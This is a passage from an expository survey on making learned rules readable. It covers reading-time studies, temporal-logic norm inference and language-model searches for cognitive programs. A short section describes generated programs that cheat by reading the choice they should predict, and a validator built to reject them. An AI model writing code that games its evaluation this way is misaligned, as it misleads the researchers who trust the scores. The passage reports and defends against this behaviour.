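| One more item in each line's conclusion | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds slower |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds slower (possibly chance) |
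| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds slower |
| Writing concepts out in place instead of defining them by name | 7.9 to 13 seconds faster |

A new concept therefore slowed readers down as much as five or six extra lines did, although the effect of extra lines was statistically clear in only one of the two versions. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier study in which people only checked recommendations, also found that new concepts slowed people down more than repetition did. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, but Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first, so participants probably took longer on difficult explanations instead of making more mistakes.

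People were faster when the whole condition appeared in the line where they needed it than when it was split into named concepts, perhaps because they could find the answer in one place. This surprised the researchers, who had expected names to help by breaking long conditions into smaller pieces. Library learning would instead name a condition whenever it recurs often enough that defining it once shortens the total description.

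This doesn't show that names are always bad for readers. Every question was about a different alien, so participants had little chance to get used to a definition. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and colleagues, in which people were sometimes faster with intermediate concepts they could recognize. The name "excused" might slow a substitute down on her first day but save her time after a month. Testing this would require participants to use the same rules repeatedly.

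### When people find the longer rule more convincing

A reader may also have to decide whether to believe a rule, and extra conditions can help with that. *On Cognitive Preferences* contrasts two descriptions of elephants. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to tell elephants from other animals. Adding size, weight, gray skin, tusks and big ears isn't necessary to identify them, but it tells the reader much more about what elephants are like.

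One machine learning method produced rules for recognizing poisonous mushrooms that often relied on a single feature, such as a foul smell. Another method produced fewer but longer rules that combined features such as a white veil, closely spaced gills and a silky stalk. *On Cognitive Preferences* argues that the longer rules look more convincing, even though the short ones are easier to apply.

To test whether people agree, the researchers generated 158 pairs of rules about mushrooms, films, traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities. Each pair contained a short rule and a long one that applied to a similar number of cases. In five experiments, 390 online participants in the United States, Britain and Canada gave nearly 3,000 judgments on a five-point scale. Short rules had no advantage, and people preferred longer ones on two of the four datasets.

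Participants judged which rule seemed more plausible and were told not to check whether the rules were correct. The study therefore measured how persuasive the rules were, and its results are compatible with those of Lage and colleagues, whose participants had to apply the rules. *On Cognitive Preferences* connects the preference for longer rules with the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge two things together more likely than one of them alone. If that explains the preference, extra conditions may make a rule more convincing without adding a better reason to believe it. Someone checking a rule for errors would then be better off with the shorter version.

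### One financial rule in four forms

*How Simple Can It Get?*, the 2026 study of financial decisions, compared different ways of writing the same model. The researchers started with an equation that predicts loan defaults by multiplying 42 features, each raised to a fitted power. They kept only a few features, then wrote the reduced model in three simpler forms. They did the same for a model that detects fraud.

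The scores below measure how well each form ranks risky cases above safe ones when risky cases are rare. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.10 on loans and 0.09 on fraud.

| Form | How it presents the loan model | Score on loans | Score on fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortened equation | Seven features multiplied together, each with its own power | 0.885 | 0.647 |
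| Directional rule | A sentence saying which features should be high and which low | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Scorecard | 1 to 5 points per condition; predict default at 11 of 17 points | 0.329 | 0.333 |
| Tally | Predict default if at least 6 of 7 conditions hold | 0.300 | 0.291 |

Dropping 35 of the 42 features from the loan equation barely changed its score, which was 0.886 for the full version. The largest drops came from replacing exact amounts with "high" or "low", as the scorecard and the tally do. The directional rule keeps the exact amounts but ignores the powers, which lowered the score a lot on loans and very little on fraud. All four forms use the same features, so counting features would not have revealed these differences.

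*How Simple Can It Get?* then showed the four forms to 36 people, without the scores. For each form, between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a particular condition affected the prediction.

For practical use, the 14 people who worked in finance or risk chose the directional rule 57% of the time and a scorecard or tally 29% of the time. The 20 AI researchers chose a scorecard or tally 72% of the time and the directional rule 18%. The study was small and exploratory, and it recorded what people said they would use, not what they used. Still, such opposite preferences would be hard to predict from the length of the rules.

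The comprehension question was too easy to separate the forms, so the high scores don't show that they are equally legible. A harder test would ask people to classify new applicants by hand. The directional rule might do badly on it, because its sentence doesn't define what counts as high or what to do when only some of the conditions hold. Its score of 0.642 comes from a computer multiplying and dividing the exact amounts, which the finance professionals would not do if they followed the sentence. The tally states how many conditions must hold, so someone who knew the cutoff for each condition could apply it exactly as the computer does.

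### Scores that stand in for readers

A score that combines several measures of complexity doesn't thereby measure readability. In *SR4-Fit*, Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026) propose a Rule Understandability Score, the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. One is higher when repeated runs of the learning method produce similar rules, another when there are fewer rules, and the third when each rule has fewer conditions.

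In their tests on American congressional elections, single decision trees scored 0.25 for understandability when predicting which party would win. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, scored 0.49. The forests did well mainly because their rules were short, with about two conditions each. Because the score averages the three numbers, short rules can make up for having far too many of them. But to work out a forest's prediction by hand, a reader would have to apply the rules of every tree and combine the results. When the task was to predict each party's share of the vote, the trees scored 0.60 and the forests, whose rules were no longer short, scored 0.08.

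Halstead effort counts only operators and variables, so names don't affect it. Renaming `earlier_offenses` to `x7` throughout the librarian's program would leave the score unchanged, but a new colleague could no longer tell what the program checks.

Response times like those measured in Lage and colleagues' experiments would be a better basis for a proxy for readability. An algorithm could add about one second for each line and six for each new concept, and give little weight to repetition, which many existing methods try to remove. These figures would apply only to similar readers and tasks. A librarian who has said "excused" for years doesn't need six seconds to understand it, and nobody has measured how long a borrower would need to find out that the rule had wrongly counted a hospital stay as unexcused.

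## How are norms and task specifications inferred as logical formulas?

A goal is something a person tries to bring about, while a norm forbids or requires certain conduct whatever the person's goal. A librarian may want books back on time and her colleague may want a quiet evening, yet both can follow the norm "no charge before a reminder". Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built this difference into a simulation in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Each agent has its own reward function, but the same norms apply to all agents. Each norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation.

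A norm applies to people whatever their goals, so an observer can look for actions that people with different goals all avoid, even when this leaves them worse off. If hungry agents keep walking past apples in someone else's territory, a norm against taking them is a better explanation than a shared dislike of those apples.

People mostly follow rules, so records of their behavior contain few violations. If an act never occurs, it may be forbidden, or people may simply not want to do it. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) simulated agents that crossed a grid from left to right and were not allowed to move diagonally up and to the left. Their method found other prohibitions but missed this one, because hardly any agent would have made that move even if it were allowed.

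A reward function can approximate a prohibition with a penalty, but an agent will accept the penalty if it gains enough elsewhere. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must reach a charging tile without touching lava. A reward inferred from demonstrations kept the robot out of the lava, but with one of the charging tiles removed, the same reward led it through the lava. Rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can lead to different behavior in a new environment, and a rule that simply forbids lava avoids this problem.

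### Formulas about the order of events

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds a few operators for time to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if". G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". The librarian's norms might include these:

| Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| G ¬(charge ∧ hospital) | Never charge a borrower who is in hospital |
| G (request → F answer) | Every request eventually gets an answer |
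| ¬charge U reminder | No charge before the reminder |

(Strictly, the last formula also requires that a reminder eventually goes out.)

Formulas like these can depend on what happened earlier, while a standard reward function looks only at the current situation and action. In another task from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, a robot that has stepped in water must dry itself before recharging. Their formula, which uses operators for the past, is H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)). It means that whenever the robot is on a yellow charging tile and has ever touched blue water, it has not touched water since it last stood on a brown drying tile. Most readers would prefer a plain English version of the rule, such as "don't recharge while wet".

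### Why a perfect fit can explain nothing

Suppose that the library has a record of 20 late books. In every case the librarian sent a reminder and recorded a charge. She sent the reminder first in 18 cases and recorded the charge first in two. (The figures are invented.) An observer considers two formulas:

- the vacuous rule, F reminder: a reminder eventually goes out;
- the order rule, ¬charge U reminder: no charge before the reminder.

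The vacuous rule fits all 20 cases and the order rule fits 18, so an observer who only counted violations would choose the vacuous rule. But someone who took the two steps in random order would also satisfy the vacuous rule every time, while satisfying the order rule only half the time. The librarian's 18 out of 20 is therefore worth explaining.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, score a formula by how much better it fits the observed behavior than random behavior. A formula's violation cost is the smallest number of time steps that one would have to delete from a record of behavior to make the formula true, with later steps counting for less. They subtract the violation cost of random behavior from that of the observed behavior, so lower scores are better. They also score each formula by its number of symbols. A genetic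 algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines formulas, looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of formulas for which neither score can be improved without worsening the other.

In the library, deleting the early charge repairs each of the two bad cases, so the order rule has a cost of 2 if all steps count equally. Random order would have an average cost of 10, which gives the rule a score of 2 − 10 = −8. The vacuous rule scores 0 − 0 = 0. The order rule explains more but has four symbols instead of two, so both rules are on the frontier. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the choice to the system's designers, who decide how much weight to give simplicity.

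In their experiments, the inferred formula depended on whether they scored outcomes or actions. In one experiment, an agent tried at every step to reach a good state but succeeded only 1% of the time. When they scored the outcomes, the correct formula, "always good", tied with a formula that can never be true, and 18 of 20 runs returned only the impossible one. When they scored the agent's actions instead, all 20 runs found the correct formula. Inferring a norm from an agent that fails through bad luck therefore requires considering what the agent was trying to do.

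In the other experiment, a simulated robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". None of the runs returned that formula, but they all returned "the room is always clean", even though the room was never clean during the demonstrations. This formula scored well because random behavior would have left the room dirty for longer. They also all returned a formula meaning that the room will always be clean sooner or later, which beat the true rule on both scores and had three symbols instead of five.

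Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas may describe the robot better, since they lead to identical behavior. That is reasonable for predicting this robot. But a robot that used a mop would satisfy the simpler formulas and break the original rule, so someone who wanted to know the original instructions would get the wrong answer. More demonstrations in the same room would not help. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested that the observer could instead ask for demonstrations in new environments, and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) explores asking questions that distinguish between candidate formulas.

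Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues combine the comparison with random behavior into a single score. Let N be the number of demonstrations, p the share that satisfy the formula and q the probability that random actions would satisfy it. If p is at least q, the score is

N · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

and the formula's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. They rule out formulas with p below q, on the assumption that a demonstrator does at least as well as chance. The score measures how surprising the demonstrations would be if nobody were trying to satisfy the formula.

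For the vacuous rule, p and q are both 1, so the score is 0. For the order rule, the score is 20 × (0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 7.4, which makes it roughly 1,570 times as probable as the vacuous rule. Unlike MDL, this score doesn't penalize longer formulas.

In their experiment, the robot already knew that it should recharge and avoid lava. A person gave five demonstrations to convey that it should also dry off first. The program searched 930 candidate formulas in about 95 seconds and picked the right one. The result is impressive for five examples, but it covers only one task, and the researchers had made sure that the right formula was among the candidates. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of the demonstrations.

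### How many violations can a norm survive?

The order rule has two violations. Whether it survives them depends on how often the scoring method expects people to break their own norms.

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Ankit Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) builds every formula from three kinds of clause: something must always hold, something must eventually happen, or one thing must come before another. The method gives each formula a prior probability and updates it with one of two likelihoods.

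The "complexity-independent" likelihood gives a demonstration a probability of 1 − ε if it satisfies the formula and ε if it does not. With ε at 5%, the demonstrations are (0.95/0.05)² = 361 times as likely under the vacuous rule as under the order rule, because two of them violate the order rule.

The "complexity-based" likelihood favors more demanding formulas. A formula with n clauses has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes every clause true, so each demonstration that satisfies the formula counts in proportion to 2ⁿ. In this system, the order rule is the vacuous rule plus one ordering clause, so each compliant case doubles its odds against the vacuous rule. Shah and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation cancels four compliant demonstrations. The two violations therefore cancel eight of the 18 doublings, leaving ten, which favor the order rule by 1,024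 to 1.

In a simulated task of visiting four places in order, the complexity-based likelihood recovered the full task better than the complexity-independent one, which favored simple, uninformative formulas. Shah and colleagues then recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces. The correct rule was to place all the required pieces, with any stacked ones in the order dinner plate, small plate, bowl. With one prior, the method found this rule every time. With another, which favored longer chains of steps, the most probable formula also required placing the fork before the spoon.

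Nobody had asked for that, but 67 of the 71 demonstrations did it. Each of the other four cancels four of these, or only 16 in total. In Hart's terms, the method had inferred a rule from what was only a habit. Tolerating occasional lapses keeps the method from rejecting real norms, but it also lets in patterns that people follow without caring about them. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to learn from examples labeled as unacceptable, which supply the violations that ordinary records lack.

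Scobee and Sastry tolerate no violations at all. They assume that the observer already knows the reward R and wants to find the constraints on how people pursue it. A path ξ that the constraints allow has probability

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^R over all allowed paths. Forbidding some paths makes Z smaller and every remaining path more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probable paths without removing any path that someone took. If most people would normally walk through the middle of a room and nobody does, something is probably in the way.

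The librarian's two early charges rule out the order rule immediately. If someone first removed those two cases as mistakes, the order rule would forbid half of all possible cases and double the probability of each of the 18 cases left in the record, making the whole record 2¹⁸, or 262,144, times as probable. Deciding what counts as a mistake before the method starts therefore determines the result. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and suggest relaxing it.

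Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan treat violations as unlikely but possible. Their observer works out how an agent would plan if a norm applied, then calculates how probable the agent's actions are under that plan. Suppose each action has a 95% chance of complying if the order rule applies and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The record of 18 compliant actions and 2 violations then favors the order rule by (0.95/0.5)¹⁸ × (0.05/0.5)², or about 1,040 to 1.

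| How the formula is scored | Choice for the librarian |
| --- | --- |
| Share of cases satisfied | Vacuous rule, 100% to 90% |
| Violation cost and length (Kasenberg and Scheutz) | Both stay on the frontier |
| Surprise compared with random actions (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues) | Order rule, 1,570 to 1 |
| Complexity-independent likelihood (Shah and colleagues) | Vacuous rule, 361 to 1 |
| Complexity-based likelihood (Shah and colleagues) | Order rule, 1,024 to 1 |
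| Most probable constraint without violations (Scobee and Sastry) | No constraint |
| Planning under a shared norm (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan) | Order rule, 1,040 to 1 |

Methods with ratios of several hundred to one disagree about the winner, so the large ratios don't mean that the evidence is strong. The methods disagree because they make different assumptions about lapses and about what people would do without the norm, and the 20 cases can't settle either question.

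### Learning norms from a community

Watching several people gives an observer more evidence about a norm they share. In the simulation by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, agents collect apples near a river that gets dirtier over time. One norm forbids entering a square with apples in someone else's territory. Another requires agents in the cleaner's role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five such norms and judged which of 68 candidates were in force.

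After 300 steps, the newcomer had learned 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. It had accepted roughly 13 norms, of which about four were correct. A reader could understand any one of them and still badly misunderstand the community.

Some of the false norms came from what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. Nobody had moved under those conditions because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. Other false norms overlapped with one another, since the method evaluated each candidate separately and couldn't account for evidence that another norm already explained.

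The newcomer also missed a real norm, which required farmers to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers often had trouble catching up with the cleaner. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm a probability of only 0.4 on average, because it couldn't distinguish a norm that people fail to meet from one that doesn't exist.

### What the formula language excludes in advance

Suppose the librarian's two early charges happened in the last half hour of the day, when one case in ten arises. The rule "no charge before the reminder, except in the last half hour" then fits all 20 cases. If the order were random, a case would satisfy this rule 55% of the time, so its score under the method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues is 20 × ln(1/0.55), or about 12. That makes it about 100 times as probable as the order rule. But if the formula language has no term for the time of day, no method can infer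 this rule, and the two cases will look like lapses.

Someone also has to define the terms used in the formulas. For the dinner table, Shah and colleagues specified in advance which positions counted as correct and when a person's wrist was too close to the centerpiece. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) searches a far larger class of specifications but still builds them from a few predefined terms. Scobee and Sastry's constraints apply to single states, actions or features, so they could express the order rule only if the current state recorded whether a reminder had gone out. *ILCL* (2025) addresses this gap by learning logical constraints from demonstrations that follow rules about time.

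A language with no limits would be worse, however. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination of situations and actions can be a constraint, the best-scoring choice is always to forbid everything that nobody did. The score used by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues has the same tendency, since among formulas satisfied by the same demonstrations, the most restrictive always scores highest. Limits on the language therefore keep formulas readable and also prevent the method from simply forbidding whatever was not observed.

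Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the constraints reproduced the behavior closely, but many were false. They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It correctly detected an obstacle in the middle but also wrongly marked three squares outside it as forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the same trade-off as a penalty on the number of constraints, with a weight the user must choose.

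*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier instead of inferring a formula. The classifier separates the states that an expert visits from those that a reward-seeking agent would visit, and the method uses several tasks with different known rewards to find a constraint common to all of them. This method needs no list of candidate formulas, but it does not produce a norm that a newcomer could read.

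### Language models as a source of candidate norms

A language model could suggest norms that researchers had not thought to list. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan proposed using one to supply the prior, so that observed behavior would raise or lower the probability of each suggestion. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes an earlier system in which a language model suggested likely goals and Bayesian inference evaluated them. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions as code from expert demonstrations, and an evolutionary search to improve them. Other systems, such as *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), translate English into temporal logic, which helps when someone has already stated the rule but not when an observer has to infer it.

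*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models infer norms without a separate scoring method. A model joined 5 to 9 simulated agents in a setting such as a café and had 200 steps to work out a hidden norm, for example which door to use or how to queue. Breaking the norm was always physically possible but led to a visible sanction. The 50 norms were deliberately arbitrary so that models could not rely on familiar customs. Each model then had to complete new tasks using its final written statement of the norm.

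Claude Opus 5 completed the tasks without a violation 55.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%. The model could usually follow a written norm, so most of its failures came from failing to infer the right one.

The models' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed norm without being sanctioned, and dropped the belief only after it was sanctioned for a different reason. The belief was readable, and counting the unsanctioned violations would have been enough to reject it.

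## What happens when programs are searched for that reproduce behavior?

A formula can't include the time of day if its language has no term for it. A general-purpose programming language avoids this limit because a program can define whatever quantities it needs, store them and update them after every event. But there are too many possible programs to try them all, so researchers used to write programs by hand or assemble them from a small set of approved parts. Language models now narrow the search by proposing programs like those a researcher might write, and a computer tests each one against the recorded behavior.

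Much of this work uses bandit tasks, which take their name from slot machines. A person or animal chooses repeatedly among a few options and learns from the rewards. The standard handcrafted program keeps a value Q for each option and updates it after each choice:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If Q is 50, the reward is 80 and α is 0.3, the new value is 59. The program then gives options with higher values a higher probability of being chosen. People learn at different speeds, so the computer fits α separately to each person's choices. The language model can change everything else, including what the program remembers and how it updates its memory.

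### Writing, fitting and revising

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system for this kind of search, called CogFunSearch. The system keeps a collection of programs and prompts a language model to improve on some of the better ones. It then fits and scores each new program, and uses the successful ones as starting points for later programs. The discovered programs predicted the choices of people, rats and fruit flies better than the best handcrafted models.

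In *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior*, an early report on the rats, a simple neural network still predicted the rats' choices significantly better than both the handcrafted and the discovered programs, so the choices contained patterns that none of the programs captured. The search also produced better programs when the prompt described the data and suggested a type of learning model, so the results depend partly on what researchers already expect. According to *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), a summary of the project, the team chose its final programs mostly for accuracy, although the search had also produced simpler ones.

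Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, built a lighter system called GeCCo. A language model reads a description of the task, some participants' choices and a code template, then writes three programs. The computer fits them to a second group of participants and scores them with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

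where k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices and L the likelihood. Lower scores are better. With 100 choices, an extra parameter has to raise ln L by more than 2.3 to be worth including. The language model then sees the best program so far and tries again. After ten rounds, the researchers test the winner on a third group.

GeCCo's programs matched or beat the best published models of decision making, learning, planning and memory. In the decision task, people compared two options on four features of known reliability. The published model gave each feature its own weight, which took four parameters. GeCCo's program replaced them with a single parameter d and valued each option at

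Σ xᵢvᵢdⁱ⁻¹,

where xᵢ is the option's score on feature i and vᵢ is that feature's reliability. If d is 0, only the first feature counts. If d is 1, every feature counts in proportion to its reliability. This program had an average BIC of 39.4, compared with 52.0 for the published model, so here the model that was easier to read also scored better.

Rmus and colleagues then compared their programs with Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, using Centaur's performance as an estimate of how predictable people are. The programs did about as well as Centaur on decisions and planning, and slightly better on memory. On the learning task, the programs' average prediction error (negative log-likelihood) was 26.2, against 53.6 for Centaur. Rmus and colleagues conclude that the programs capture most of what can be explained. But the programs halved Centaur's error on the learning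 task, so Centaur was far from the limit of predictability there, and we can't tell from this comparison how much is left to explain.

BIC is also a poor measure of how hard a program is to read, because it counts only parameters and not the rest of the code. Wang and colleagues used Halstead effort for this reason. All their programs had the same number of parameters and the same amount of data, so BIC's complexity penalty would have been the same for a short program and a very long one.

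### Programs that cheat

A program that receives the record of a whole session at once can also score well by looking up the choice it is supposed to predict, or a later reward that reveals the choice. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) uses a component called a Validator to catch such programs. It scrambles the data after a given moment and rejects any program whose prediction for that moment changes. It also rejects programs that use the current choice, give different outputs for identical inputs, or count backward from the end of a list. In Python, `data[-1]` means the last item, so a program that uses it on the first trial may be reading the end of the session.

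Another component, the Cleaner, looks for redundant parameters. Suppose a program multiplies every reward by a and then by b. The values 2 and 3 give the same predictions as 1 and 6, so a psychologist who interpreted a as motivation and b as attention would be reading meaning into arbitrary numbers. When the Cleaner detects parameters that rise and fall together, or that hardly vary between people, it prompts the language model to merge or remove them. The simpler program replaces the original if its BIC is about as good.

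Kwon and colleagues tested the system on planning, learning and memory tasks, and its programs performed competitively with the standard models on all three. Without the Validator, programs tended to break the rules, and their parameters were less consistently linked to separate measures of people's cognition. Readers can easily miss this kind of error because a program that improperly uses the answer may differ from a valid one by a single index.

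### Searching for accuracy first, then simplicity

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) aimed to match the accuracy of neural networks with programs that people could read. Their system, DataDIVER, uses AlphaEvolve, the same program-search tool that Wang and colleagues used. One stage optimizes only for accuracy, and the next simplifies the resulting programs.

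They applied it to five datasets. In each, they searched for programs using half of the subjects and scored the programs on the other half. Each program's parameters still had to fit the individual, so the computer fitted them to a subject's even-numbered sessions and predicted the odd-numbered ones, then did the reverse. A good program therefore had to work for new subjects, and its parameters had to work for new sessions. (Each fly had only one session, so the researchers pooled the flies.)

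The table shows the results for the most accurate programs. Leads are measured in percentage points of the average probability that a model assigned to the choice actually made.

| Subjects | Choice | Lead over the handcrafted model | Lead over a recurrent neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Four keys that paid 1 to 100 points | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats | Two ports with changing chances of reward | 0.50 | No significant difference |
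| Fruit flies | Two odors in a Y-shaped maze | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys | Three images, with new ones sometimes replacing old ones | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats (two-step task) | Two actions, each usually leading to a different outcome | 1.4 | 0.17 |

The programs and the networks differed by only 0.05 points on average across the datasets. But that average includes the monkey data, on which the network did worse than even the handcrafted model, probably because it had too little training data. On the human data, where the handcrafted model had the most room for improvement, the network still did better than the programs.

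The programs also did well when they generated whole series of choices by themselves, the kind of test Centaur had struggled with. Past rewards and choices influenced the simulated choices much as they influenced the real ones. The handcrafted models failed to reproduce many of these patterns.

All this accuracy made the programs much more complex. On average they had 12.7 times the Halstead effort of the handcrafted models, although they had only 2.7 times as many lines. The formula explains how these figures can differ so much. Halstead effort is

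E = (η₁ / 2) · (N₂ / η₂) · (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(η₁ + η₂),

where η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of different operators and operands (variables and constants), and N₁ and N₂ count every use of them. Writing the same code out twice doubles N₁ and N₂ but leaves η₁ and η₂ unchanged, so the effort quadruples. For a single line, the learning rule Q = Q + α(r − Q) has an effort of about 84 if we ignore the parentheses, while Q = r has an effort of about 2.4.

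One of the most accurate programs tracked 20 internal variables and contained several versions of the same kind of update. Its thorough comments and familiar variable names did little to make it readable, because the code was long and repetitive and its operations were complicated.

### How much simplicity costs

The second stage starts from the programs on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and Halstead effort. It asks the language model to simplify them and rejects any result whose accuracy falls below a floor. The floor lies partway between the handcrafted model's score s_B and the best program's score s*:

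floor = s_B + a(s* − s_B),

with a set to 50%, 75% or 90%. For example, if the handcrafted model scores 50% and the best program scores 54%, the floors are 52%, 53% and 53.6%.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites each simplified program to make it easier to read. An automated test then checks whether the rewritten program gives the same outputs as the simplified one on 100 random sequences of ten steps. Of 43 programs, 41 passed. Because the sequences are so short, the test could miss differences that appear only later in a session.

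| Program | Share of the accuracy gain it had to keep | Halstead effort compared with the most accurate program | What the researchers thought of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High floor | 90% | 30% | Often impossible to understand fully, but usually a source of testable ideas |
| Medium floor | 75% | 14% | Fully understandable with moderate effort |
| Low floor | 50% | 9.8% | Readily understandable |

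The low-floor programs were even simpler than the handcrafted models, with 59% of their Halstead effort on average. All these figures are averages of separate ratios, so multiplying them gives misleading results. Of the 58 programs from the two stages, 54 still predicted significantly better than the handcrafted models. A psychologist could therefore often have a program that was simpler and more accurate than the existing model, though less accurate than the best program available.

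The judgments in the last column come from the people who built DataDIVER, who know the literature and recognize at once that a variable named "perseveration" tracks the tendency to repeat a choice. They didn't ask other readers to predict what the programs would do or to find mistakes planted in them. The judgments are good evidence that specialists can use the simpler programs, but little evidence about whether anyone else can.

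### A pattern that nobody had looked for

Even these specialists misread the programs at first. In the task with four keys, the value of the chosen key seemed to follow the usual learning rule, moving partway toward each new reward. Kasenberg and colleagues then ran an automatic test that deletes or replaces each operation in a program and rescores the program. The test showed that a simpler rule would work, in which the latest reward completely overwrites the old value (Q = r). The values of the other keys drifted toward the average of recent rewards.

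Together, these two rules predict that the most recent reward should encourage a person to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards should encourage switching. Under the usual learning rule, both would encourage repeating. Suppose someone presses the same key twice and earns 90 points, then 50. The key's value is now 50, and the 90 no longer affects it. But the 90 raised the recent average, which made the other keys more attractive.

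Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data and found the predicted pattern. The last reward made people more likely to repeat their choice, and rewards from two to ten choices earlier made them more likely to switch. Two of the programs also suggested that a single different choice can wipe out the habit built by a long run of the same choice. This also appeared in the data, where the chance of returning to a key after one switch rose with the length of the run up to about five choices, then fell.

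The researchers knew to check for both patterns because they could read the programs. A neural network's predictions alone would have given them no reason to look for either. Because they used the same dataset as in the search, the check confirms that the patterns are real features of these people's choices but not that they would appear in a new experiment.

The handcrafted model of monkey behavior adds a novelty bonus to the expected reward of every new image. The bonus then has to fade at the same rate as memories of reward, so the model underestimates how strongly monkeys prefer images they have just seen for the first time. Eight of the nine simplified programs kept novelty and reward in separate variables, which challenges the handcrafted model's assumption that the two are combined. If monkeys' brains also keep them separate, brain recordings might show a distinct signal for each.

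The same language model wrote all eight programs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight researchers would be. Kasenberg and colleagues describe the programs as candidate hypotheses that scientists still have to evaluate. The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' programs for rock-paper-scissors. Among their best programs, the simplest one for people and the simplest one for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned the value of each move and tried to predict the opponent, but Gemini's program tracked the opponent in more detail.

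### Programs that reproduce a single mistake

DataDIVER's programs assign probabilities to thousands of choices. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, by Solim LeGris and colleagues, instead requires a program to reproduce one particular answer. The answers come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few input grids and the outputs that a hidden rule produces from them. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell.

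In one puzzle, the rule is to color every shape blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent wrong answer fits a rule that colors the rightmost shape red instead. That rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third, so someone who checked only the first two would accept it.

LeGris and colleagues' method, Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis (BCSS), starts with a program for the correct rule, written in a small language with 160 functions for handling grids. A language model receives this program and a person's wrong answer, then suggests changes to a few lines to reproduce that answer. It makes 15 attempts for each answer. BCSS runs every edited program and keeps those whose output matches the person's answer.

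The researchers first removed answers that looked like slips, such as large grids with only one or two wrong cells. Of the remaining 7,402 wrong attempts, BCSS captured 3,636, or 49.1%. Some of these matches are inexact, because the method allows up to two cells to differ on grids of ten or more cells. The language model's suggestions helped. On the puzzles with human-written reference programs, BCSS captured 52.5% of wrong attempts, compared with 25.8% for a search through more than 16 million single-line changes.

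The resulting programs were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct ones for the same puzzles. This might mean that people oversimplify, but BCSS itself favors short programs, because it replaces lines without adding any and deletes lines that no longer affect the output. To measure this bias, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers. Those programs came out 5.2% shorter, which leaves 13.9 percentage points that the bias doesn't explain. On the other puzzles, where a language model had written the reference programs, 21.5 points remained.

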